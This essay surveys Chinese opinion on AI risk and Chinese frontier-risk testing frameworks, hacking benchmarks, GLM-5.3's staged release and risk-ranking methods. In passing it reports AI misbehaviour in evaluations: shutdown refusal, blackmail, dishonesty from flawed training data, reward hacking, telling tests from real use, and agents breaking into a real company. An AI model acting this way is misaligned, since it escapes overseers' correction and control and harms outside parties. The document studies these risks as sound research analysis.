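Few good surveys measure how many people in China share the scientists' worries. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, a review for Concordia AI, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) judged the available polls to be "of limited quality". None had a fully representative sample, and the samples in polls on frontier AI were far from representative. Researchers have since run larger surveys, but these mostly cover trust and regulation and include little about catastrophe.

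### Students at two elite universities

The most detailed survey on extreme risks covers students at Tsinghua and Peking University, many of whom will go on to influential careers. Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 of them in April 2024, about half at each university, and published the results as *Survey* in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. They recruited through online forums open only to current students and paid each participant a few yuan.

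Eighty percent of the students surveyed agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5 percent disagreed. Asked whether they worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17.3 percent said they did and 63.7 percent said they did not. The students ranked misaligned AI last among five possible causes of human extinction, less likely than nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

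AI's last place is easy to overinterpret. American adults also ranked AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question in 2023. When the Chinese students ranked the risks of AI itself, existential risk got the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy. It fell to third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li also counted lower choices. The reported options don't include fraud or unemployment, so the ranking doesn't show whether students would put those present risks ahead of extinction.

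The survey found that 85.3 percent of respondents agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 6 percent disagreed. It also found that 60.7 percent rejected the statement that AI will develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The summary at the top of the article misprints the 85.3 percent as 31 percent and the 60.7 percent as 7 percent.

The students were less calm than the 80 percent figure suggests. Thirty-one percent worried about AI's effects on their daily lives and 49 percent did not. By comparison, 72 percent of American adults in a Rethink Priorities survey said they worried little or not at all. Thirty-five percent of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. In polls a year earlier, between 51 and 61 percent of Americans had supported a pause.

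Corvino and Li warn against extending their results to the rest of China and acknowledge that students may have given the answers they thought were safe. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to supply a WeChat ID to get paid, and on the two most political questions, about regulation and cooperation with the United States, the majority agreed with the government. Translation was another problem, because "transformative AI" has no natural Chinese equivalent. The students instead read about "frontier AI" (前沿人工智能), which may bring to mind the best chatbot of 2024 rather than a technology that remakes society.

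### Zeng Yi's surveys and the effect of wording

Three years earlier, a survey from Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence had produced a very different figure for existential risk. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They defined "strong AI" as both AGI and superintelligence. Of their participants, 68.4 percent said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans and 77.1 percent said people should develop it, so many must have held both views.

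The surveys behind the 68 percent figure from 2021 and the 17 percent figure from 2024 used different samples and questions, so the drop does not show a trend. Zeng and Sun asked about strong AI. Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about machines with AI, and only half of those students expected AI ever to become more intelligent than humans. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be deadly may still not worry about it if they think nobody will build it.

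A third survey, which used different wording, got a different result. In March 2024 the state-backed news outlet *The Paper* found that 63 percent of its respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35 and that it is unclear what "loss of control" meant in the poll. Respondents could also agree that AI "might" lead to loss of control while thinking it unlikely. People can cite different surveys to argue that Chinese people fear extreme risks or that they dismiss them.

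Surveys of Chinese AI researchers are even scarcer, and the 2021 survey comes closest to being one. About 29 percent of its participants were AI scholars or developers, and 63 participants had honors from the main Chinese computing and AI societies or from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In this group, 72.1 percent saw an existential risk and 79 percent wanted strong AI developed. The share who saw an existential risk was higher than among all participants, but the group is so small that the difference amounts to two or three people. Across the whole sample, participants outside AI were more convinced of the danger than those working in it.

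Zeng and Sun distributed their questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, and Huang Tiejun helped them reach the societies, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. The forecasts are also dated. A fifth of the honored experts thought autonomous AI would reach at most the level of a fruit fly by 2030. The forecast for strong AI is often misreported. The most popular choice was 2050, and 89 percent is the total share who chose any date, including "after 2120". Corvino and Li report that total as around 90 percent expecting strong AI only after 2120.

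The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence ran a second survey in the days after the pause letter of March 2023, which Huang signed. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports that 566 people had answered by April 4. The letter's proposal to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 was supported by 27.4 percent, and another 5.7 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. A further 30.6 percent opposed a pause, and 29.5 percent thought it would not work. But 90.8 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did 81.4 percent of respondents who worked on large models. A framework is easy to approve of, however, because the word can cover anything from a form to fill in to a ban on release.

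### The general public since 2024

The best sample of the Chinese public comes from a household survey by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) used the survey's 10,294 valid face-to-face interviews, conducted in 31 provinces between October 2024 and February 2025. On a scale of one to seven, people rated AI's benefits at 4.97 and its risks at 4.50. The risk questions included lost jobs, privacy, biased algorithms and wider ethical problems. Acceptance varied by product, from 5.66 for household robots to 3.96 for virtual companions.

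Those averages for benefits and risks leave out more than a third of the people interviewed, because Ding and colleagues dropped everyone who answered "do not know" on key questions. That left 6,617 people, nine in ten of whom had finished high school. The dropped answers suggest that a large part of the public has no settled opinion about AI.

Commercial polls find more enthusiasm. In a 2025 KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69 percent of people in China said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 83 percent of respondents in China said they were excited about AI, and 79 percent said they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share in any of the Asia-Pacific markets it covers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people across the surveyed countries who see more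 benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Ipsos supplied the 2025 figures for China but may not have published them itself, so they are harder to check.

Chinese opinion on AI seems to have stayed fairly stable while the technology changed. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 595,403 posts about generative AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from January 2023 to September 2024. The topics moved away from work and toward education and emotional interaction, and a deepfake scandal in late August 2024 briefly changed the discussion. But after adjusting for topic and source, the study found no systematic shift for or against AI. The Weibo data end well before the accidents with AI agents in 2026. The study also surveyed 934 adults in December 2025, but it used an online panel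 with an average age of 29 and excluded anyone who had never heard of generative AI.

### Why optimism and support for regulation go together

Corvino and Li thought it odd that students were so hopeful about AI and still wanted the government to regulate it, because optimists in other countries tend to want fewer rules. Since 80 percent of the students were hopeful about AI and 85.3 percent wanted regulation, at least 65 percent must have held both views.

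People can want rules for AI because they expect to use it. In the 2023 survey, 82.7 percent of those who opposed a pause still wanted the mandatory framework, preferring to develop AI under rules rather than stop it. Students who agreed that the government should regulate AI were also endorsing what it already did.

China stands out much more for its optimism about AI than for its support for regulating it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. On whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents averaged 5.59 out of seven, the highest of the seven countries, compared with 5.54 in Britain and 5.40 in the United States. Even that small lead may not be real, because Chinese respondents also rated every proposal they saw higher than others did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute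 to differences in how people use rating scales.

To get around this, the researchers had people choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, left the rules to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Across the seven countries, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. In China the preference for safety was much weaker and fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant without survey weights. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for governments over firms, and only they preferred national rules to international ones. This is compatible with the students' view that safety requires cooperation with the United States, since two countries can cooperate while each writes its own rules.

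Chinese respondents favor regulation in the form of government control of companies, which need not slow the technology down. The survey is weak evidence that the public wants precautions against extreme risks.

Trust in the state might explain both attitudes, since people who expect the government to keep AI in check can be more relaxed about it. Ding and colleagues offer a version of this idea based on risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when one feels protected. They found that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match), though this link disappeared for the least familiar products. They did not test whether confidence in regulators was the reason. Knowledge may be a simpler explanation, since people who understood AI better saw more of both its benefits and its risks. Lundgren and Tallberg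 found no relation between trust in government and support for regulation, but they pooled all seven countries, and China could differ from the rest.

### Why China has few "doomers"

In *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), New York Times correspondent Vivian Wang collected explanations for why China seems to have so few "doomers," a nickname for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

Everyday experience has the most evidence behind it. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen Chinese cities, most of the leading chatbots are free, and companies have built AI into map and shopping apps. Bai Guo, who teaches at a business school in Shanghai, told Wang that people find AI useful while unemployment and inequality still feel remote. Lai and colleagues found that people who used AI more often, and for more purposes, trusted it more. Trust may also lead to use, but the 79 percent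 who use tools they don't always trust show that people can use AI without fully trusting it.

Many of the scholars, investors and entrepreneurs Wang spoke to pointed to China's rapid modernization. The technology writer Afra Wang described her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying over her apartment. To someone with that history, AI looks like the next improvement. The evidence is a family story and the impressions of people who work with technology, but it fits the high optimism in other fast-growing countries. Rapid modernization doesn't explain why people in China are calm about AI, though. Ipsos found that 79 percent of respondents in India were excited about AI and 63 percent were nervous, and it described China as much less nervous.

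Some of the parents Wang interviewed let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow a harmful product. This is direct evidence of trust in state control, but it comes from only a few people and concerns toys rather than AI in general.

Censorship and the absence of independent unions explain why outsiders hear few complaints, but not why people have few. Posts about crashes of self-driving cars have drawn wide attention online before censors removed them, and state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. Unions are among the loudest critics of AI in the West, and China does not permit independent ones. The count of Weibo posts also omits those that censors deleted before the researchers collected their data.

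These last two explanations fit present risks better than catastrophic ones. The complaints in Wang's examples are about crashes and jobs, whereas state media have printed Zeng Yi's argument for going slow on superintelligence. If censorship were the main reason China has few doomers, one would expect censors to suppress warnings of catastrophe more than complaints about crashes and jobs. Censorship may still contribute indirectly, since people who rarely read about AI's failures have less reason to imagine a large one.

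### The prominent scientists and everyone else

Foreign accounts of Chinese concern about AI rely on a few people. MIRI, an American research institute that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, cites Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zhou, Ng and Tse, who follow such scientists closely, described the Chinese experts who had agreed with foreign colleagues on "red lines" for AI as a "small but influential group". These scientists look isolated, given that only 17 percent of students worried about a threat to the human race.

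The 2021 survey complicates that picture, because seven in ten of its honored experts also thought strong AI would pose an existential risk. Most of them still wanted it built, so wanting to hold back may be a more isolated position than believing in the danger. Even wanting to hold back is not so rare among students, since 35 percent of those surveyed in 2024 supported a pause. That was twice the share who feared for the human race, so at least half of the pause's supporters must have had some other reason to slow down.

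## How Chinese institutes test for extreme risks and how developers respond

Surveys show how many people fear that AI will escape human control, but not whether they are right, so evaluators try to settle part of the question with tests. They start from a feared outcome, such as an attack on a power grid, and work out what abilities an AI system would need to cause it. Then they build a task that requires the same abilities, run models on it and compare the scores with a preset limit. Skeptics and believers can look at the same score, but they still have to agree that the task resembles the danger and that the limit is in the right place.

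Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program, while safety tests measure whether safeguards prevent harmful use, such as whether the model refuses to write a virus. The worrying models score high on capability and low on safety.

### The framework from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they meant it as an example for developers to adopt, so it is not binding. A second edition followed in July 2026. That November, Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) added a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), as the companion is titled, also explains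 how the second edition works.

A developer begins by listing the ways its model could do serious harm, through misuse, accidents, loss of control or wider effects on society. It then adopts "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early signs that a model is getting close to one. The second edition sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The yellow line goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which elaborates Zhou Bowen's principle that safety should rise in step with capability. Models above the line would need stricter checks than the basic tests required for those below it.

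Next the developer tests the model and assigns it to a zone. It can release a green model with standard precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and authorization, which in practice means checking who the customers are, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and supervising where people use it. For a red model, the developer restricts its release or even its further development, and is supposed to keep reducing the risk and retesting until the result is acceptable. Committees and review boards inside the company check that staff follow the procedure.

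The link between the tests and the red lines is the weakest part. One biological red line in the 2025 edition is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the prescribed tests include WMDP-Bio for hazardous knowledge and LAB-Bench for research skills. A high score suggests that a model could help someone without training, but it doesn't show that this person would succeed with real cultures and equipment, and no particular score is equivalent to a lowered barrier.

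Tse and colleagues would judge thresholds by weighing together where people use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the damage. This is more realistic than a single cutoff, but it leaves so much to judgment that two honest evaluators could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry could choose whichever zone is more convenient.

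### What the laboratory found

The technical report published with the 2025 edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on several of these. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, the evaluation software of Britain's AI safety institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, saw Chinese and Western evaluations converging in subjects and methods.

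No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were good at changing people's minds. This was the clearest warning, and it strengthens the case for putting present risks first, since fraudsters and propagandists can use this ability now. But persuasion also matters for loss of control, because a persuasive system might convince its supervisors not to stop it.

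*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the areas with 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Chinese open-weight models. It found that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more persuasive than earlier ones. It also found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 percent of its additional training data was flawed. This finding is useful because, unlike a zone, it identifies a cause that developers can address.

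The laboratory's remedies worked better for some risks than for others. A new training method reduced models' opinion shifts under persuasion by up to 62 percent. Agents that extend their own memory and tools were harder to fix. They could pick up unsafe shortcuts in the process, and reminding them to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Taking part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, didn't seem to make agents less safe.

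### Tests of hacking

Chinese evaluators have their best evidence on cyberattacks. Liu, Yu and colleagues used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. The models quickly solved easy and moderately hard exercises but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. When a first attempt failed, they seldom found the mistake and tried a different approach.

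Such exercises are simpler than real attacks, so researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench in 2025 to make the tests more realistic. An attacking model faces several machines without knowing which are vulnerable, may have to chain several exploits, and encounters real defenses. Seven leading models completed some of the simple tasks but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none bypassed defenses such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. The February 2026 update added 17 complex scenarios, for a total of 32 environments.

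In November 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published tests of whether 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai would help a person carry out cyberattacks. The tests appeared in the same report that made loss of control a medium-to-low priority. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium and three low, and called the risk of the remaining one "controllable". According to Concordia AI, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time when users tried advanced tricks for getting around safeguards. They resisted in 53.7 percent of cases when asked to rewrite existing code for malicious ends.

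PACEbench's reassuring result and CAICT's alarming one are compatible. In late 2025, a model that could not carry out a complicated attack alone could still give an amateur a tool good enough for fraud or data theft.

Zeng Yi's Beijing institute has tested for a wider range of risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty models and found widespread weaknesses, especially in risky autonomous behavior by agents, AI for science, robots, social effects, and catastrophic and existential risks. A benchmark this broad is good for finding neglected problems but less useful for settling how likely a catastrophe is, because a poor score in the existential category shows that a model did badly on a set of tasks, and people disagree about how those tasks relate to extinction.

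### Tracking risk over time

Concordia AI repeats its tests to track changes. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform launched in late 2025 with a study of 50 models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers, which Concordia AI summarized in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The platform scores each model's capability and safety in four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises when a model gains dangerous abilities and falls when its safeguards improve. A very capable model can therefore still have a low index, as the GPT and Claude families did in all four domains.

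Over the previous year, the highest index any model had reached rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. This record can't fall, even if most new models are safer than the old ones. The index also has no natural unit, so a 50 percent rise doesn't mean a catastrophe is 50 percent more likely.

The underlying scores are easier to interpret. The best result on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, rose from 25 to 40 in a year. Four models beat human experts at finding errors in biological laboratory protocols. Safeguards were poor by comparison. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the questions, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

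To assess the risk of loss of control, Concordia AI relies partly on an honesty test called MASK. Only four models scored above 80, and 30 percent of the models tested scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may mislead people about its abilities and intentions. But honesty is a fairly indirect measure of this risk. A model can lie to please a user without being able to escape human control, and an honest model could still operate faster than its supervisors can follow, which was Zheng Nanning's worry.

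Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The most likely explanation is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests, train the model to refuse them and add a filter for the ones it misses. Chinese developers already use these methods for political content. Loss of control arises from how a system pursues an acceptable task, so there is no forbidden request to recognize. The Shanghai results also suggest that simple remedies do little, since instructions to be safe gave agents only superficial protection and removing flawed training data made models only marginally more honest. Companies also hear from customers and regulators when a chatbot explains how to make a bomb, whereas few customers complain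 that an agent might resist correction.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on July 19, 2026. It reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The first study had found rises of only 17 to 50 percent over a year. Some of the new increase could come from changes in the tests between versions, but the events of that summer make a large real increase in hacking ability easy to believe.

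### Why most tests check for compliance

Tests like these are still uncommon in China. CAICT found that Chinese and foreign evaluators use similar methods but test for different things. Foreign evaluators concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

The law explains much of this. Under the CAC's content standards, a wrong answer about national unity can keep a chatbot off the market. No rule imposes the same penalty for a poor score on a self-replication test, so a company with a limited testing budget has more reason to spend it on content compliance. Compliance is also easier to test, because officials can decide which answers they will not accept, while researchers still disagree about what a test for loss of control should contain.

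Compliance testing has some value for extreme risks, since it gives companies the staff and tools to probe their models before release, but it can't replace testing for those risks directly. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all offer chatbots that fall under the content rules, yet CAICT rated most of their coding models in its sample as medium or high risk.

In February 2026, CAICT released the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, which, according to Concordia AI, now includes model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT is now testing for risks it had ranked fairly low three months earlier.

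### Whether a contrived test says anything about the world

Many people find this testing unconvincing because evaluators invent the situation and choose the model's tools. Real networks have defenders who react, and laboratory work requires skills that nobody learns from text. A model that behaves badly in a made-up story may only be continuing the story, and the threatening emails that Andrew Yao cited came from an experiment of that kind. On this view, a yellow-zone rating describes how a model performed in a test and does not make the danger any less speculative.

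In 2026 some tests affected systems outside the test environment. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in an artificial exercise broke into a real company, Hugging Face. O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that such breakouts reveal flawed evaluations rather than rogue models. He has a point about the motive, because these were cybersecurity tests in which the agents were assigned to hack. But people can lose control of a machine that isn't rebelling, and for a time they failed to contain these systems. American courts may soon have to decide who is responsible for such failures, since AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*.

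The incidents also count against the objection that tests exaggerate the danger of AI hacking. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory found no model past the yellow line for cyberattacks, and the PACEbench researchers saw no significant threat in real attacks. Within about a year, newer systems were breaking into companies. Because those were different models, the earlier results may have been correct when they were published, but anyone who relied on them for planning would have underestimated the danger.

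It is still a good objection for other risks. A break-in at a software company is not evidence that a model can help make a pathogen or that people could permanently lose control of the model, and evaluators still have only proxies for those outcomes. A low score is not fully reassuring either because, as Tse and colleagues note, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

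### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments through the industry alliance that CAICT runs. The commitments closely resemble those that developers from several countries made at the AI summit in Seoul that May. The second round, in July 2025, put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, signatories were now to examine more closely how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields". This phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse, but it is so vague that a company could satisfy the commitment with almost any test.

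DeepSeek's absence from the second round weakens the pledge, because the company makes some of China's most capable models, but it is poor evidence that DeepSeek ignores safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. It also reported a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and new curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Signing the pledge also doesn't guarantee that a company does much safety work.

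AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated survey by an American evaluation group, lists twelve developers that have published a policy for dangerous capabilities, none of them Chinese. But a published policy guarantees little. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), no company scored above a C- for existential safety, and leading American laboratories had weakened their pledges to pause. Chinese companies have written down less than their American competitors, but the two groups may differ less in what they would do in an emergency.

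### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced on August 14, 2026, was the first prominent case of a Chinese developer withholding a model's weights because of its capabilities. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to understand real flaws and show that it can exploit them, it scored 54.4 percent, more than double the 24.4 percent of a predecessor two months older. Lü (2026) reports these figures in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai.

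Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws. Since the previous version, Z.ai had worked with Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An Xin, a Tencent laboratory and other teams to search real software for vulnerabilities. They found 2,436 in 269 projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high risk. Some could have crashed Android, Windows or macOS on a large scale. The teams have been reporting the vulnerabilities to China's national vulnerability databases so that the software makers can fix them.

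Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, but withheld the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Yang Liang wrote in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (DoNews, 2026) that the aim was to limit the model's ability to attack while keeping it useful for defense. Z.ai released the weights publicly on August 28.

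The delay was a real change of practice for Z.ai, and it put the company at a disadvantage in a market where rivals were releasing new models almost every week. But Z.ai announced the two-week schedule along with the model, before it had finished the safety work. A date fixed in advance is hard to reconcile with an evaluation that could have stopped the release. Two weeks is also a short time to repair more than a thousand serious flaws in other people's software.

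The license doesn't close the gap because few users have to pass a security review. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the requirement applies only to organizations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service. It therefore covers the largest cloud companies, which have their own security departments. Criminal groups are too small to be covered, and would be unlikely to apply for a review even if they were required to.

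### The argument over open weights

Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, monitor their use or force anyone to install a fix. The yellow-zone precautions in the Shanghai framework all depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Tse and colleagues concede that these precautions no longer work once the weights are public. They propose instead that a developer fully release a model only if the remaining risk would be acceptable even after someone deliberately removed its safeguards.

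Removing safeguards from an open-weight model is not very hard. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after additional training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Altering the largest models still requires expensive hardware and expertise, which keeps most individuals from doing it. But this offers limited protection, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else. For this reason, Tse and colleagues would count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

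Some arguments for releasing model weights also concern safety. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and some research on models' internal workings is possible only with the weights. A hospital or a bank can run a model without sending its data abroad. Cybersecurity teams can adapt a model to their own networks without depending on a few companies, mostly American, that might cut them off. Open release also gives more power over AI to countries that can't train such models themselves. If an open-weight model only provides what criminals can already get elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk.

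These benefits are all real, but the last argument gets weaker each time it is used. Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues accept this and want developers to review the cumulative trend. The argument is weakest for the best models. When GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the leading closed models on CyberGym, nobody could say that the same ability was already free to download.

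Money is also a factor, because developers can give away weights and still earn from selling access to the model on their own servers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made this point about Moonshot AI to Scientific American. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework for open weights, earns part of its income from open-weight models. As one would expect given that interest, the framework largely treats release as the normal outcome. It suggests that developers should often ask which channel to use rather than whether to release at all.

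The most durable safeguard it recommends is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. This works better against biological misuse than against hacking. A general model can do without detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a model that is good at finding and fixing flaws in code will also be good at finding flaws to exploit. Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing information.

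The companion framework leaves out loss of control on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This may be right in that publishing the weights doesn't make a model more likely to escape its users' control, but open release probably makes loss of control harder to prevent or stop. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends that where harm may be widespread and hard to reverse, systems be tested for dangerous abilities before deployment and that people keep the means to take them over, roll them back or shut them down. The developer of a closed model can do this for all users at once, but everyone who runs a copy of an open model has to do it separately, and some of them may not want to.

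## How Chinese institutes rank severe but uncertain risks

Officials need more than test scores to divide a budget between AI risks. They have to compare fraud, which happens every day and can be counted, with superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and whose harms they can only imagine. CAICT, TC260 and an expert group of the World Internet Conference have each published a non-binding method for ranking AI risks. All three methods can be used to justify acting on fraud and hacking now, but they differ on superintelligence, mainly because they treat low probability differently.

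### CAICT's three variables

CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. It set out this method on November 24, 2025, in a document that ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* calls the "AI Safety/Security Research Report".

According to Concordia AI, CAICT gives high priority to risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems, but it gives no specific examples. Data leaks from chatbot services in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, but the harm is relatively small. Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI get "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe, but it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature. The lowest level can include uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage and risks that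 have not yet reached the physical world.

A medium-low rating is not a dismissal. CAICT also wants long-term monitoring of these risks and technical preparation for them as AI's abilities grow.

English readers may know this rating of loss of control by the word "speculative", which comes from Concordia AI's own comment on the findings. The reasons Concordia AI attributes to CAICT are narrower. "Speculative" suggests that the evidence is thin, but a risk can be unlikely in the next few years and still rest on solid evidence, as a major earthquake in a particular city does.

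CAICT came closer to that claim two months later, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research Report on AI Safety Governance", January 2026). In discussing companies' trouble assessing the effects of their systems, the report says that the probability of some events is "hard to calculate" (难以计算). It gives one present risk and one catastrophic risk as examples: AI replacing jobs, and people using AI for biological and chemical weapons. This difficulty is a problem for a method that requires a likelihood for every risk it ranks.

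The same report contains evidence that could justify ranking loss of control higher. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs. It also describes research on superintelligence as moving from theoretical discussion to early practice. If so, the technology is maturing, and CAICT's own method would give loss of control a higher priority.

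Maturity is the least clear of the three variables. In the published examples it refers to the technology that causes the risk, but a technology that doesn't exist yet can't cause an accident this year, so the likelihood score should already reflect its immaturity. Scoring maturity separately counts it against future risks twice. For example, if data leaks get invented scores of 2 out of 5 for severity and 5 each for likelihood and maturity, while loss of control gets 5 for severity and 1 each for the other two, data leaks lead by 12 to 7 when the scores are added. Without maturity, they lead by only 7 to 6. CAICT may combine its variables differently, but any method that gives maturity a separate weight will tend to favor risks from existing products.

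CAICT's ranking leaves out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which are central to most discussions of AI catastrophe. Concordia AI was surprised to find no discussion of them in the November report, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed their importance in public.

### The World Internet Conference report

The CAC organizes the World Internet Conference, China's most prominent forum on internet governance. Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the conference's November 2026 report on frontier AI. People from CAICT, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed, but the conclusions represent only the writing group's views. Zeng has argued for years that superintelligence calls for caution, so the report's position on superintelligence is not a neutral sample of Chinese expert opinion.

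Qiao and colleagues divide risks into five areas: misuse and crime, false information, failures of critical systems, slow effects on society, and catastrophic or existential risks. They use model tests, incident records and expert judgment to assess which areas already cause harm, and conclude that the first three are the most pressing. An OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026.

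The monitor collects media reports and sorts them automatically, so part of the increase may reflect growing press interest, as the report acknowledges. Media counts also favor harms with an identifiable victim and a date, so they cover effects on employment less well. The report cites a Bank of Korea study which found that the number of employed South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, but the bank could not determine how many of those AI had eliminated.

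The evidence for catastrophic risks comes mostly from capability tests and experts, and people understand too little about what would trigger a catastrophe. Up to this point, the report lists risks in a similar order to CAICT, with common harms ahead of catastrophic ones.

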